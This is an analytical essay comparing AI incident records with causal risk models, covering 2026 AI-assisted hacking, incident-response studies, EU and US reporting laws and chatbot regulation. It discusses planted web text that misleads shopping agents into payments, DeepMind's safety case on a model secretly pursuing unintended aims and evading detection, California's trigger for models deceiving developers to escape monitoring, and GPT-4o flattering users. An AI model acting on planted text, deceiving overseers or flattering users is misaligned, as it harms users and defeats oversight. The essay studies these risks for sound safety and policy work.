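Events in the autumn of 2026 moved in that direction. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate had risen roughly eightfold, and many of these breaches are thought to involve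 AI. In early December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported.

Some details also fit the models' assumptions. SaferAI assumed that attackers would get around AI companies' safeguards or use open models, and the British agency described attackers using cheap open models and illegally resold access. The agency also said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. This fits a model that starts from ordinary crime and increases the number of attempts.

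Even so, the agreement is weak evidence for the models, because almost anyone would have predicted a rise. Suppose a sound model would get the direction right 95% of the time, and a worthless one 90% of the time. Someone who gave SaferAI's models a 50% chance of being sound should raise that to about 51%.

SaferAI estimated yearly losses in dollars for nine narrow types of attack, while the Japanese figures count reported breaches of all types, and a breach may cost almost nothing or ruin a company. The reports also don't show how many of the attacks would have happened without AI. Some of the increase could reflect better detection and reporting.

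The AI behind the attacks was also newer than the AI in SaferAI's main estimates, and progress has been faster than expected. The UK's AI Security Institute measures the length of cybersecurity tasks AI can complete by how long they take a human expert. In November 2025, it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, but by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The first rate implies nearly a threefold increase over a year, and the second nearly a sixfold one. Newer AI models have since exceeded the earlier projections. If losses in 2026 were far above SaferAI's figures for October 2025, outdated inputs could explain the gap even if the method is right.

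A more demanding back-test would use predictions that a worthless model would probably get wrong. For example, SaferAI found the largest relative increase in phishing by amateurs, one of nine scenarios. If a sound model would pick the right scenario half of the time and a random guess one time in nine, a correct prediction would raise the chance that the model is sound from 50% to about 82%. Murray and colleagues also found that AI helped attackers most with three kinds of action: getting into a system, running malicious code and doing the final damage. Investigators could check this by recording where in each attack criminals used AI.

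Loss figures could also help settle whether SaferAI's human experts or its language model gave better estimates for ransomware attacks on smaller companies. The two sets of estimates were so far apart that even imprecise figures could show which was closer, provided SaferAI first updated the estimates for the AI capabilities of 2026 and published them before seeing the figures. Someone would then have to add up the losses from this type of attack and estimate what they would have been without AI. Current records are poorly suited to this because the usual systems for tracking software vulnerabilities do not normally note whether AI played a part.

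## What each method teaches the designers of AI systems

Designers have to decide what to repair, what to test and where to add a safeguard before anyone has tested every risk model against real losses. They could use incident records to find harms they had not expected, and pathway models to see where to interrupt a harm. Researchers have looked for unexpected harms by comparing the risks people had listed in advance with the incidents journalists later reported.

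### Foreseen and reported harms

Developers who share an AI model on the website Hugging Face often add a model card, a page describing the model and its limits. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, collected all 461,181 cards on the site in July 2024. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and most of those sections still contained the site's unfilled template. After removing copies, the researchers had 2,672 cards, and they used a language model to help extract a list of 2,863 risks. They compared these risks with 967 from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which draws on academic and industry frameworks, and with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

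Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic content (44% of warnings) and about technical faults and limits (37%). These two types made up 27% and 24% of the incidents, so developers were worrying about real problems. The gaps are in the other types:

| Type of risk | Developers' warnings | Researchers' lists | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
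| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | Under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Most of the malicious incidents involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Developers seldom mentioned these, and some of their warnings were too vague to act on. One card for a video generator listed the risk "outputs realistic faces", but a designer cannot tell from this who might misuse the faces or how to stop them.

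Rao and colleagues conclude that researchers also overlook malicious use. That seems too strong, since malicious use made up 17% of researchers' risks and 22% of incidents. The finding about developers is firmer, but for this comparison the team counted all 37,401 warnings, including copies, so a paragraph that thousands of developers had pasted from a popular model counted thousands of times. The incident figures are also biased, because a deepfake scam makes a better news story than a slow decline in working conditions. Social and economic harm made up 18% of researchers' risks and 4% of incidents, which could mean that researchers worry too much about it or that journalists rarely report it.

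Companies' reports to investors are another place to look for foreseen risks. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used language models to sort 9,001 incidents and the AI risks in 18,229 company filings into the same 24 types. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident.

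In 950 of these cases (50%), the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. In another 845, it disclosed the risk both times. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as false answers and malfunctions, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure has fallen since the release of ChatGPT, from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

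These filings are weaker evidence than model cards of what designers foresaw, because a company's engineers may know about a risk that its lawyers consider irrelevant to investors. The study also matches warnings to incidents loosely, counting a general warning about inaccurate AI as disclosure of a particular false answer. And it leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, although Alphabet is the only registered company linked to more incidents than OpenAI.

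The filings are more useful for seeing whether companies acknowledge a risk once it has caused harm. In 1,049 cases, the company had not disclosed the type of risk before the incident, and it disclosed it afterwards in only 99 of them (9%). Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to add details of the product, technology or harm to its warnings.

### Harms that a test of the AI model could miss

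Even a developer who foresees the right type of harm may look for its cause in the wrong place. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, studied 1,331 reported incidents involving children, most of them from the OECD's monitor. They read the reports and chose one main failure for each incident:

| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people designed, deployed or governed the product | 779 | 59% |
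| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The AI model's own behaviour | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

Three of the cases show why the difference matters to a designer. At a high school near Baltimore, a weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The detector's error was ordinary, and the school could have required a person to check the image before anyone called for an armed response. In Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app to make fake nude images of classmates. Limits on what the app would generate could have protected the girls in the pictures, but protections for its users could not, because the girls had never used it. A 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. Jiao and colleagues point out that a conversation can do harm over time even if no single reply breaks a rule,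 so a test that grades replies one by one would miss the danger.

Jiao and colleagues conclude that an AI model can pass every benchmark and still cause severe harm. The cases make this plausible, but the researchers ran no benchmarks and did not check which of the models involved had passed any. A better benchmark might also catch some of the 779 failures outside the model. For example, Snap's chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, which the researchers treat mainly as a deployment failure. A tester could find that fault by opening an account with that age.

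The annotators agreed only moderately on the main failure, scoring 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But they disagreed most about closely related labels, such as whether a company had broken a social norm or a regulation. Both labels fall within the 779, so that total is probably more reliable than the counts for the individual labels.

### What people did after an incident

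Designers learn from an incident only if they change a system because of it. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, using one news article per entry. A language model listed the actions people took after each incident, then sorted them into 32 types. The researchers took 23 types from an existing MIT taxonomy of safety measures and added nine, including lawsuits, compensation and denial, to fit what they found in the news.

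The model found no response in 2,803 entries. The researchers classified nearly all the rest, 6,893 entries, many of which had several responses. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest of the three databases:

| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory action | 34% to 45% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30% to 43% |
| Restricting or withdrawing a system | 20% to 25% |
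| Compensation or other financial and market measures | 13% to 16% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3% to 4% |

These figures probably understate repairs, because engineers can retrain an AI model without announcing it, while lawsuits are public. They also include promises, such as the technology site CNET telling staff in January 2023 that it would stop using AI to write articles, after errors in earlier ones. By February it was reportedly preparing to start again. The language model was given only the names of the 32 types, without definitions, so it could have labelled a police inquiry into a scammer as an "incident investigation" even if no engineer had examined the system. Popchanovska and colleagues stress that they recorded what people reportedly did, not whether it worked.

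Richards and colleagues wanted to find out which incidents draw a serious response, so they examined the 48 incidents for which editors of the AI Incident Database had tagged at least one report as a response. Only five of the 163 tagged reports were official statements volunteered by companies responsible for the incidents. The rest were mostly reactions from victims, schools and politicians, or companies' comments to journalists. In the official statements, the companies said they intended to learn but did not explain what they had learned or would do differently.

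Richards and colleagues found that incidents were less likely to have a tagged response when it was obvious who was responsible. The same organisation had built and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a response. Incidents in which neither the developer nor the deployer was known made up 9% of the total but 29% of those with a response. Most of these incidents involved deepfakes, and the responses came from people who wanted new protections. After students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of classmates, parents organised meetings, the police investigated, and state politicians promised a new law.

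Organisations responded more seriously when someone could put pressure on them. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages, but it opened an inquiry within a month when a later incident harmed another organisation. Detroit's police changed how they used facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. But Richards and colleagues found no responses from large technology companies when another business had deployed their language models, and hardly any when a government system had harmed the public.

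These patterns are tentative because they come from only 48 incidents, and the comparison between Microsoft's two responses rests on a single pair of cases. But Allmendinger and colleagues give other examples that fit these patterns. The driverless car company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023, and Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Both companies were under pressure from regulators or courts. A clear incident record may not be enough to make a company act, but a regulator or claimant can use it.

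### Choosing a safeguard and a test

Pathway models help designers decide where to put safeguards. Once designers have drawn the routes to a harm, they can start by looking for a step that many of the routes share, because one safeguard there can block several of them.

In the invented payment example, planted text on web pages caused about 133 losses. Suppose that thieves with stolen passwords cause another 60 by paying themselves directly from customers' accounts. The company can afford one of two measures. A better filter would halve the losses from planted text but not reduce those from the thieves. A one-day hold on every payment to a new recipient would let customers catch 40% of both kinds of loss.

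| Route | Losses | Prevented by the filter | Prevented by the hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text | 133 | 67 | 53 |
| Stolen password | 60 | 0 | 24 |
| Total | 193 | 67 | 77 |

The hold prevents more losses overall, although it is the weaker measure against planted text. The filter prevents about 13 more losses from planted text, but the hold makes up for this once password theft causes more than about 33 losses. Before deciding, the company only needs to know whether losses from password theft are well above or below 33.

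Incidents do not always share a step in their causal pathways. The three cases involving children needed changes in three different places: a school's procedure, an image generator and a chatbot's design. Jiao and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of protection. Adding up the benefits of each layer can overstate the total protection, because safeguards often fail together.

If every route to a harm requires the same ability, a developer can test for that ability instead of testing every route. Google DeepMind used this approach in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers had not intended. It reasoned that the model would need both to be very good at avoiding detection and to understand its own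 situation. Evidence that the model lacked either ability would therefore be enough, and DeepMind tested for both.

The argument depends on the claim that severe harm requires those abilities. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) checked the claim about avoiding detection against accidents that did not involve AI. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, someone with the necessary access had made a change, and the ordinary checks failed to stop it even though nobody had hidden anything.

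The CrowdStrike case is good evidence against the claim, because it shows that a harmful change can get through normal checks without anyone being exceptionally skilled at hiding it. The Knight Capital case is weaker evidence. The reviewers had defined severe harm as more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties, and the firm lost less than half the financial threshold. Still, designers can combine the two methods by using a model to identify the assumption that matters most, then searching past accidents for a counterexample before anyone relies on the assumption.

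### How strong a safety argument must be

A designer also has to decide how much evidence is enough. Engineers in older industries demand more when a failure could kill someone than when it would only be inconvenient. Barrett and colleagues applied the same principle to DeepMind's safety case, using three questions from car safety:

- How severe could the harm be?
- How often would the system be in a position to cause it?
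- How likely is it that people could bring the situation under control?

The reviewers worked out their own pathways to answer these questions, in general terms and without probabilities. On the first question, DeepMind was already concerned with severe harm. The second answer depended on what DeepMind meant by "internal deployment", which could cover a few research teams or much of Google's workforce of roughly 185,000. The third was uncertain because an AI system can produce more work than people have time to check. The reviewers concluded that the safety case needed a high standard of evidence.

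The reviewers thought the evidence did not meet that standard. DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that the AI model did poorly on those particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use, where it might have other tools and more information. For a low-risk product, the same test results might have been enough. The pathways changed how much evidence the reviewers thought a developer should have.

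The reviewers reached this verdict after setting out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. That approach helps counter a developer's optimism but can lead to excessive demands. They had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether it had used the safety case in a real decision or written it as research. The review took six people about one day a week for three months. A developer that releases a new AI model every few weeks would struggle to do this for every release, and would probably have to reuse most of the argument and examine only what had changed.

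### Narrow patches and unused safeguards

Some evidence supports the common worry that designers who learn from incidents fix the last failure but not similar ones. Allmendinger and colleagues observe that a repair usually addresses one failure of one system, while the same type of risk exists in the company's other systems. For example, after Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund rule, the airline said it would update the chatbot, which would not protect another company's customers. A repair can also work without teaching designers much about the cause, as when OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o without establishing which change had made the new one flatter users.

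Incidents can also lead to broader repairs. Meta removed face recognition from Facebook, which also prevented failures that nobody had reported. Repairs are narrow partly because engineers read one record at a time. An engineer who reads only about the bag of chips may retrain the detector to recognise snacks. An engineer who reads all 1,331 incidents involving children would notice how often the problem was outside the AI model, and might add a human check that also catches mistakes about umbrellas and musical instruments.

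Pathway models also raise a worry, that they lead designers to build safeguards against harms that never come. This is harder to assess, since a harm may fail to appear because the safeguard worked or because there was never much danger. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and halves the chance of a $500 million disaster. If the yearly chance without it is 1%, the safeguard prevents $2.5 million in expected losses a year and is worth having. If the chance is one in 10,000, it prevents only $25,000 a year, far less than it costs.

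It would take a very long time to learn from experience which of the two risks is correct. Even without the safeguard, the chance of ten years with no disaster is about 90% at the higher risk and 99.9% at the lower one. Ten years without a disaster are therefore almost no evidence that the money was wasted, and no evidence that it was well spent. The designer has to rely on tests of the individual links, or on safeguards that also prevent common harms. The one-day hold would be worth having for its protection against ordinary password theft, even if nobody ever planted text on a web page, provided customers would put up with the delay.

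A more practical danger is that an elaborate model of one harm takes attention away from a simpler harm. Barrett and colleagues note that ordinary unreliability could also cause severe harm, without any hidden aims. A team that tested only for secret plans could miss that. Incident records help correct this because they include many simple mistakes.

### Harm before and after a change

The best way to settle these arguments would be to measure harm before and after designers made a change, and to compare changes prompted by incidents with changes prompted by causal pathway models. None of the studies of incidents and responses described here did this. Allmendinger and colleagues cite two findings that come close. When US mine operators had to include safety records in their reports to investors, fewer people were injured. AI companies reduced the gaps in their systems' error rates after an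 independent audit published them. The first finding did not involve AI, and the second concerned errors rather than the harm they caused. In both cases, the pressure came from publicity, so neither shows which method gives designers better ideas.

Waymo's cars are a more direct example, but they don't yet give a clear answer. In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall over a software fault that could make its cars drive past stopped school buses with flashing lights or extended stop arms. It had finished updating the affected cars the month before. In November 2026, the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate and said most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according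 to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

The count shows that the problem continued after the update, but not whether the update made it less frequent. The cars may have encountered more stopped buses after the update, and people may have reported more of the incidents once the first investigation was in the news. To judge the update's effect, the regulator would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered in each period, which Waymo could estimate from its vehicles' recordings.

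Even then, a reliable comparison would take a lot of data. Suppose the cars wrongly passed one bus in 1,000 before the update and one in 2,000 after it. Researchers would need about 47,000 encounters in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A company could hardly justify leaving a known fault in half of its cars near schoolchildren, but for less dangerous faults it could make a fairer comparison by giving the repair to a random half of its users first. Changes in the news or the season would then affect both groups equally.

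## What each method gives regulators

Waymo's regulator could open an inquiry into the school bus repair because US law requires car companies to report crashes and fix safety defects. For most other AI systems, comparable duties are new or have not taken effect yet. Legislators have used both methods in writing these duties. Some laws require companies to report harm that has occurred, and others require them to model harm that could occur. Still others restrict a feature because legislators believe it leads to harm, even if nobody has proved it.

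### Duties to report incidents

| Law | Who must report | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Probably covers no systems until December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models | Applies, and the EU can enforce it |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier (most advanced) models | Applies |
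| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Starts in 2027 |

Article 73 covers systems in sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, and was due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force. The text adopted by Parliament and the Council of the European Union (2026) postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amending law does not postpone Article 73 itself, but the article seems to have nothing to apply to until those rules start.

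Even then, most systems already on the market will be exempt unless their providers significantly change the design. Early reports will therefore come mainly from new or redesigned systems, and a regulator who overlooked this could conclude that newer systems are more dangerous.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Enforcement began a year later, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. These providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them. The European Commission published a reporting template in November 2025. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an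 admission of wrongdoing.

### What counts as a serious incident

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

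The European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires a provider to report a serious incident immediately once the provider has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The provider must also meet a deadline that runs from when it becomes aware of the incident: two days for an infrastructure disruption or a serious incident that also breaks EU law on a wide scale across several countries, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for anything else.

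The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) uses a but-for test to decide whether an AI system's malfunction caused harm. The malfunction is a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. The cause can also be indirect. If software misreads a medical scan and a doctor relies on that reading to choose the wrong treatment, the software has indirectly caused the harm. The draft excludes harm from uses nobody could reasonably foresee.

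As in the GPT-4o example, the test can miss a contributing fault when two others would have been enough to cause the harm, so a provider could honestly conclude that its own fault made no difference. The draft's reference to probability helps when the facts are uncertain, but not when everyone agrees that the other two would have been enough.

Few providers could finish an investigation in 15 days, so the law allows an incomplete first report. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The European Commission's examples are overwriting training data and modifying log files. For many systems built on a company's own general-purpose model, the AI Office can also order the company to keep data and explain how the system works. These powers could preserve the logs that news-based databases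 lack, if the company still has them when someone notices the harm.

The reports will be less useful as statistics. Providers must report a likely link, so the total will include cases that investigators later attribute to something else. It will also leave out some cases that are reported under other laws. If AI in a medical device injures a patient, for example, the provider reports the injury under medical device law, and Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights for such devices. A count of Article 73 reports would therefore miss almost all injuries from medical AI.

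### Events that cause no harm

The EU definition requires actual harm, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that one of the four triggers in California's definition can apply before anyone is hurt. That trigger is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It does not apply if the developer was running a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The other three triggers are unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury.

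Developers have 15 days to report any of these to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York has adopted the same definition. An earlier version of its law would have tied reporting to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

Even the fourth trigger is narrow. SB 53 probably did not require a report of the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, because nobody died and the models were not trying to deceive Anthropic. The invented laptop payment would also fall outside all four laws, since a shopping agent is unlikely to count as high-risk in the EU and one customer's loss is far short of a catastrophe.

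The public will see little of what companies do report. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU has no mandate to combine or publish the reports it receives, and neither California nor New York requires public disclosure. Researchers will still rely largely on news stories to learn about the serious cases that regulators know most about.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to give users a way to report problems and to tell the government about "illegal content". This could help the government control what chatbots produce, but it doesn't measure how many people chatbots harm.

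### Duties to model risks

The EU also relies on modelling for the most severe risks. Companies can use its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to model each systemic risk they identify, building on scenarios of how it could occur. They must use methods that are at least "state of the art", but the code does not prescribe a particular one.

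Several of the methods described earlier could qualify, and they produce different kinds of results. One company might follow SaferAI and report a range of yearly losses, another might follow Wisakanto and colleagues and report a risk level from a table, and a third might use STPA and submit a list of safety requirements. Even if all three did careful work, an official could not use the results to tell which company's model was the most dangerous.

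The flexibility is sensible because a required method based on the hacking tests of 2025 would be out of date by now. Nobody has shown which method predicts best, so requiring one could also commit the whole industry to a poor choice.

Regulators could get comparable results without requiring every company to use the same method. They could give every company the same few scenarios and require each to state its estimate for every link in the causal pathway, with evidence. Bank regulators do something similar when they test banks against the same hypothetical recession. If two companies' estimates of how much AI helps a ransomware gang differed tenfold, the AI Office would know which assumption to investigate. Companies would still have to model risks they identify themselves, because otherwise they could all miss a pathway that the shared scenarios leave out.

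Similarly, the code and Article 72 of the AI Act require companies to collect and analyse data after release, but Mengesha and colleagues note that neither specifies how to analyse it. The amended Act requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template for high-risk systems by 2 September 2027. If the template included a field for exposure, such as the number of decisions a system made each month, officials could calculate harm rates as well as count incidents.

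### Rules about design

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A system can break this rule before anyone has used it to hurt someone. According to the text published by the Council of the European Union, it does so if its design makes such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and it lacks reasonable safeguards. Incidents matter too, because the safeguards must also correct misuse that people have observed or reported.

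The causal pathway behind this rule is short. An official can ask the system for such an image and see whether it produces one, and few people doubt that the image harms the person in it.

Rules about companion chatbots rely on a much longer pathway, from a friendly or flattering design through emotional dependence to isolation or self-harm. Sixteen US states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, most of them aimed at emotional harms such as dependence and self-harm. Virginia's legislature sent two bills to its technology commission, JCOTS, for study:

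| | House bill (HB 635) | Senate bill (SB 796) |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Bans companion chatbots for under-18s if they can encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations, among other things | Requires large operators to detect emotional dependence and reduce its risks |
| Reminders | The chatbot says it is not human every 30 minutes | The same, and at each login |
| Incidents | Companies publish an anonymised list of incidents, and quarterly figures such as referrals to mental health help | Companies report deaths, suicide attempts and severe injuries to the Attorney General within 15 days |

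The commission recommended legislation even though it had found little evidence of a general causal link.

### Acting before the cause is settled

The commission mainly argues that some users have suffered extreme harm and companies have not shown that they will prevent it voluntarily. It compares chatbots to social media. A 2019 review covered more than 80 earlier reviews and major studies of digital technology and teenagers' well-being, and found a small negative correlation, mostly from weak studies with mixed results. Years later, researchers still disagree, partly because companies control the data. A legislature that waits for proof could wait indefinitely, and companies would have little reason to help produce it. JCOTS also cites evidence given to the British government that harm to individuals has often been enough to justify regulating other unsafe products.

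The case for waiting is that a rule can do harm by restricting features that help some people. Follow-up questions can prolong an unhealthy conversation, but they can also help someone learn. In one US survey, nearly 40% of teenagers who used AI companions said they had applied social skills practised with them to real relationships. A rule could also fail because it covers the wrong products. In a British survey of teenagers who used AI companions, 78% preferred ChatGPT, which is not marketed as a companion. A ban on companion products would leave most of that use untouched unless the law defined them broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots.

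The choice depends partly on whether legislators would change the law when better evidence came in. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that a feature causes serious harm. If it does, banning it would prevent 30 serious harms a year. Either way, the ban would cause six a year, because some people would lose support that had been helping them. On average, the ban would prevent a net 0.3 × 30 − 6 = 3 serious harms a year.

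These are the expected results over ten years, as net harms prevented:

| Policy | A study settles the question after two years | Nobody ever settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the feature permanently | 30 | 30 |
| Wait, and ban it only if a study shows harm | 58 | 0 |
| Ban it now, and repeal the ban if a study shows no harm | 64 | 30 |

A ban with a review does at least as well as the other options in both columns. But if the chance that the feature is harmful is below 20%, the ban does more harm than good in the first two years, and waiting is better. The result also depends on legislators repealing a ban that turns out to be useless, which they may be reluctant to do after a child has died.

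A ban can also prevent the study that would settle the question, because if every chatbot in a country changes on the same day, researchers have no similar group of users to compare. A state could avoid this by introducing a rule in stages. It could, for example, require the reminder that a chatbot is not human every 30 minutes for a random half of users and every two hours for the rest, then compare how long people stay and whether they seek help. The commission recommends that legislators review the effects of any law they pass, but without a comparison group, it would be hard to separate those effects from the effects of other changes in chatbots.

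Some rules need much less evidence because they rely on fewer causal links. A requirement to respond properly when a user mentions suicide rests on only two assumptions, that chatbots sometimes fail to do so and that a good response is better than a bad one. Testers can check the first directly. In a 2025 study of 25 chatbots, researchers posed as teenagers in a health crisis. General-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with 22.2% for companion chatbots.

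The evidence justifies requiring crisis responses now, but it gives weaker support for a rule against emotional dependence, such as a ban on a warm tone. In the trials described earlier, friendlier chatbots increased attachment but did not clearly increase loneliness within four weeks. Those trials included only adults, so their results may not apply to minors.

### Proving causation in court

Someone who has been harmed may sue before any regulator acts, and must then prove what caused that particular injury. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes this easier. It treats software as a product and will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

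The claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the court has to presume some of these in certain circumstances:

- It presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- It presumes the causal link if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
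- It can presume either or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

The company can rebut each presumption. The second uses a general causal claim to support a specific one, so trials and well-tested pathway models could help decide individual cases. If a law requires chatbots to offer crisis resources and a company's chatbot does not, a court could presume a defect. A bereaved family would then have to show that suicide is a typical result of such a defect, and the company could respond with evidence about the person's illness. So if legislators based the law on a presumed pathway, it could make it easier to win a claim based on the same pathway.

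The directive allows compensation only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the destruction of personal data. The customer in the laptop example lost only money, so they could not claim under the directive.

It also only partly removes the legal deterrent to keeping candid records that McGregor describes. A company that hides its records risks a presumption against it, but companies must disclose only the evidence they have, so one that never investigated has less to hand over.

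### Choices in designing a reporting system

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim compare reporting systems in nine US industries. They find that few systems successfully combine learning from failures with holding companies responsible, because people report less if they expect a fine. NASA's confidential system for aviation avoids this problem because a different agency regulates the airlines and mostly cannot use the reports to punish anyone.

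This arrangement is hard to copy. US railways set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing, since they compete intensely and already withhold technical details. A voluntary system that protected people's identities could still attract individual employees and users, who have less to lose commercially.

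Mandatory reporting can work even when nobody learns much about causes. After US states required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%, perhaps because companies became more careful. But some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts in which the thief also took the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer complaints about breaches. A vague definition of a "serious incident" could similarly let AI companies avoid reporting.

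Investigators could learn a lot from near misses, but healthcare has up to 300 of them for every harmful event, by one estimate. At that ratio, 50 serious AI harms would come with up to 15,000 near misses, more than an agency could investigate. Most industries therefore make near-miss reporting voluntary.

Governments also have to decide who can report. In a European survey, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency. A government that relied on a public hotline would miss most of the problems that consumers report to companies.

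CSET's hybrid proposal is meant to address these problems together by combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from the public. All reports would use the standard components that Sidhu and colleagues list: the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the context. The proposal also covers near misses. The OECD's 29-field form is designed more for comparing countries, and the European Commission wants its own reporting to match the OECD's where possible.

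McGregor advises governments, more narrowly, to start with security incidents. They would clearly label the data as security data, and companies object less to sharing it than to a public record of injuries. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define the main terms and create a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary reports. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that autumn makes the need for security data more urgent. But a government that collected only security data would learn little about impersonation, faulty benefit decisions or chatbots that encourage self-harm.

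### Causes for some decisions, counts for others

Much of the disagreement about what a report should contain comes from people who have different decisions in mind:

| What the regulator wants to do | Counts | Causal detail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a new kind of harm | One credible report is enough | Hardly any |
| Decide whether a harm is becoming more common | Needed, along with exposure | Not needed |
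| Order a company to repair a system | Not needed | Needed for that system |
| Restrict a feature across an industry | Needed to judge the scale | Needed as a general claim |
| Prepare for a harm nobody has suffered yet | None exist | Needed, from a pathway model |
| Fine a company for reporting late | Not needed | Only enough to show a likely link |

Mengesha and colleagues show what an analyst can learn by combining incident counts with data on exposure, or how much a system is used. They call a harm "concentrating" when fewer people use a system but each use has become more dangerous, and they recommend protecting the remaining users. When use and danger per use are both growing, they recommend urgent investigation. An official can use these trends to decide how quickly to act and where to look, but still needs a causal model to choose between a better filter and a one-day hold on payments.

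A regulator can estimate how common a cause is without investigating every incident in full. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 short reports a year about payments by shopping agents. It could investigate every very large loss and a random 100 of the other cases, using its legal powers to obtain the logs. If a weak filter was a cause in 30 of those 100 cases, it was probably a cause in between 21% and 39% of all the reported cases without very large losses. That would be precise enough to decide whether filters need their own rule. An agency that investigated only cases covered in newspapers could not make this estimate, even if it investigated the same number.
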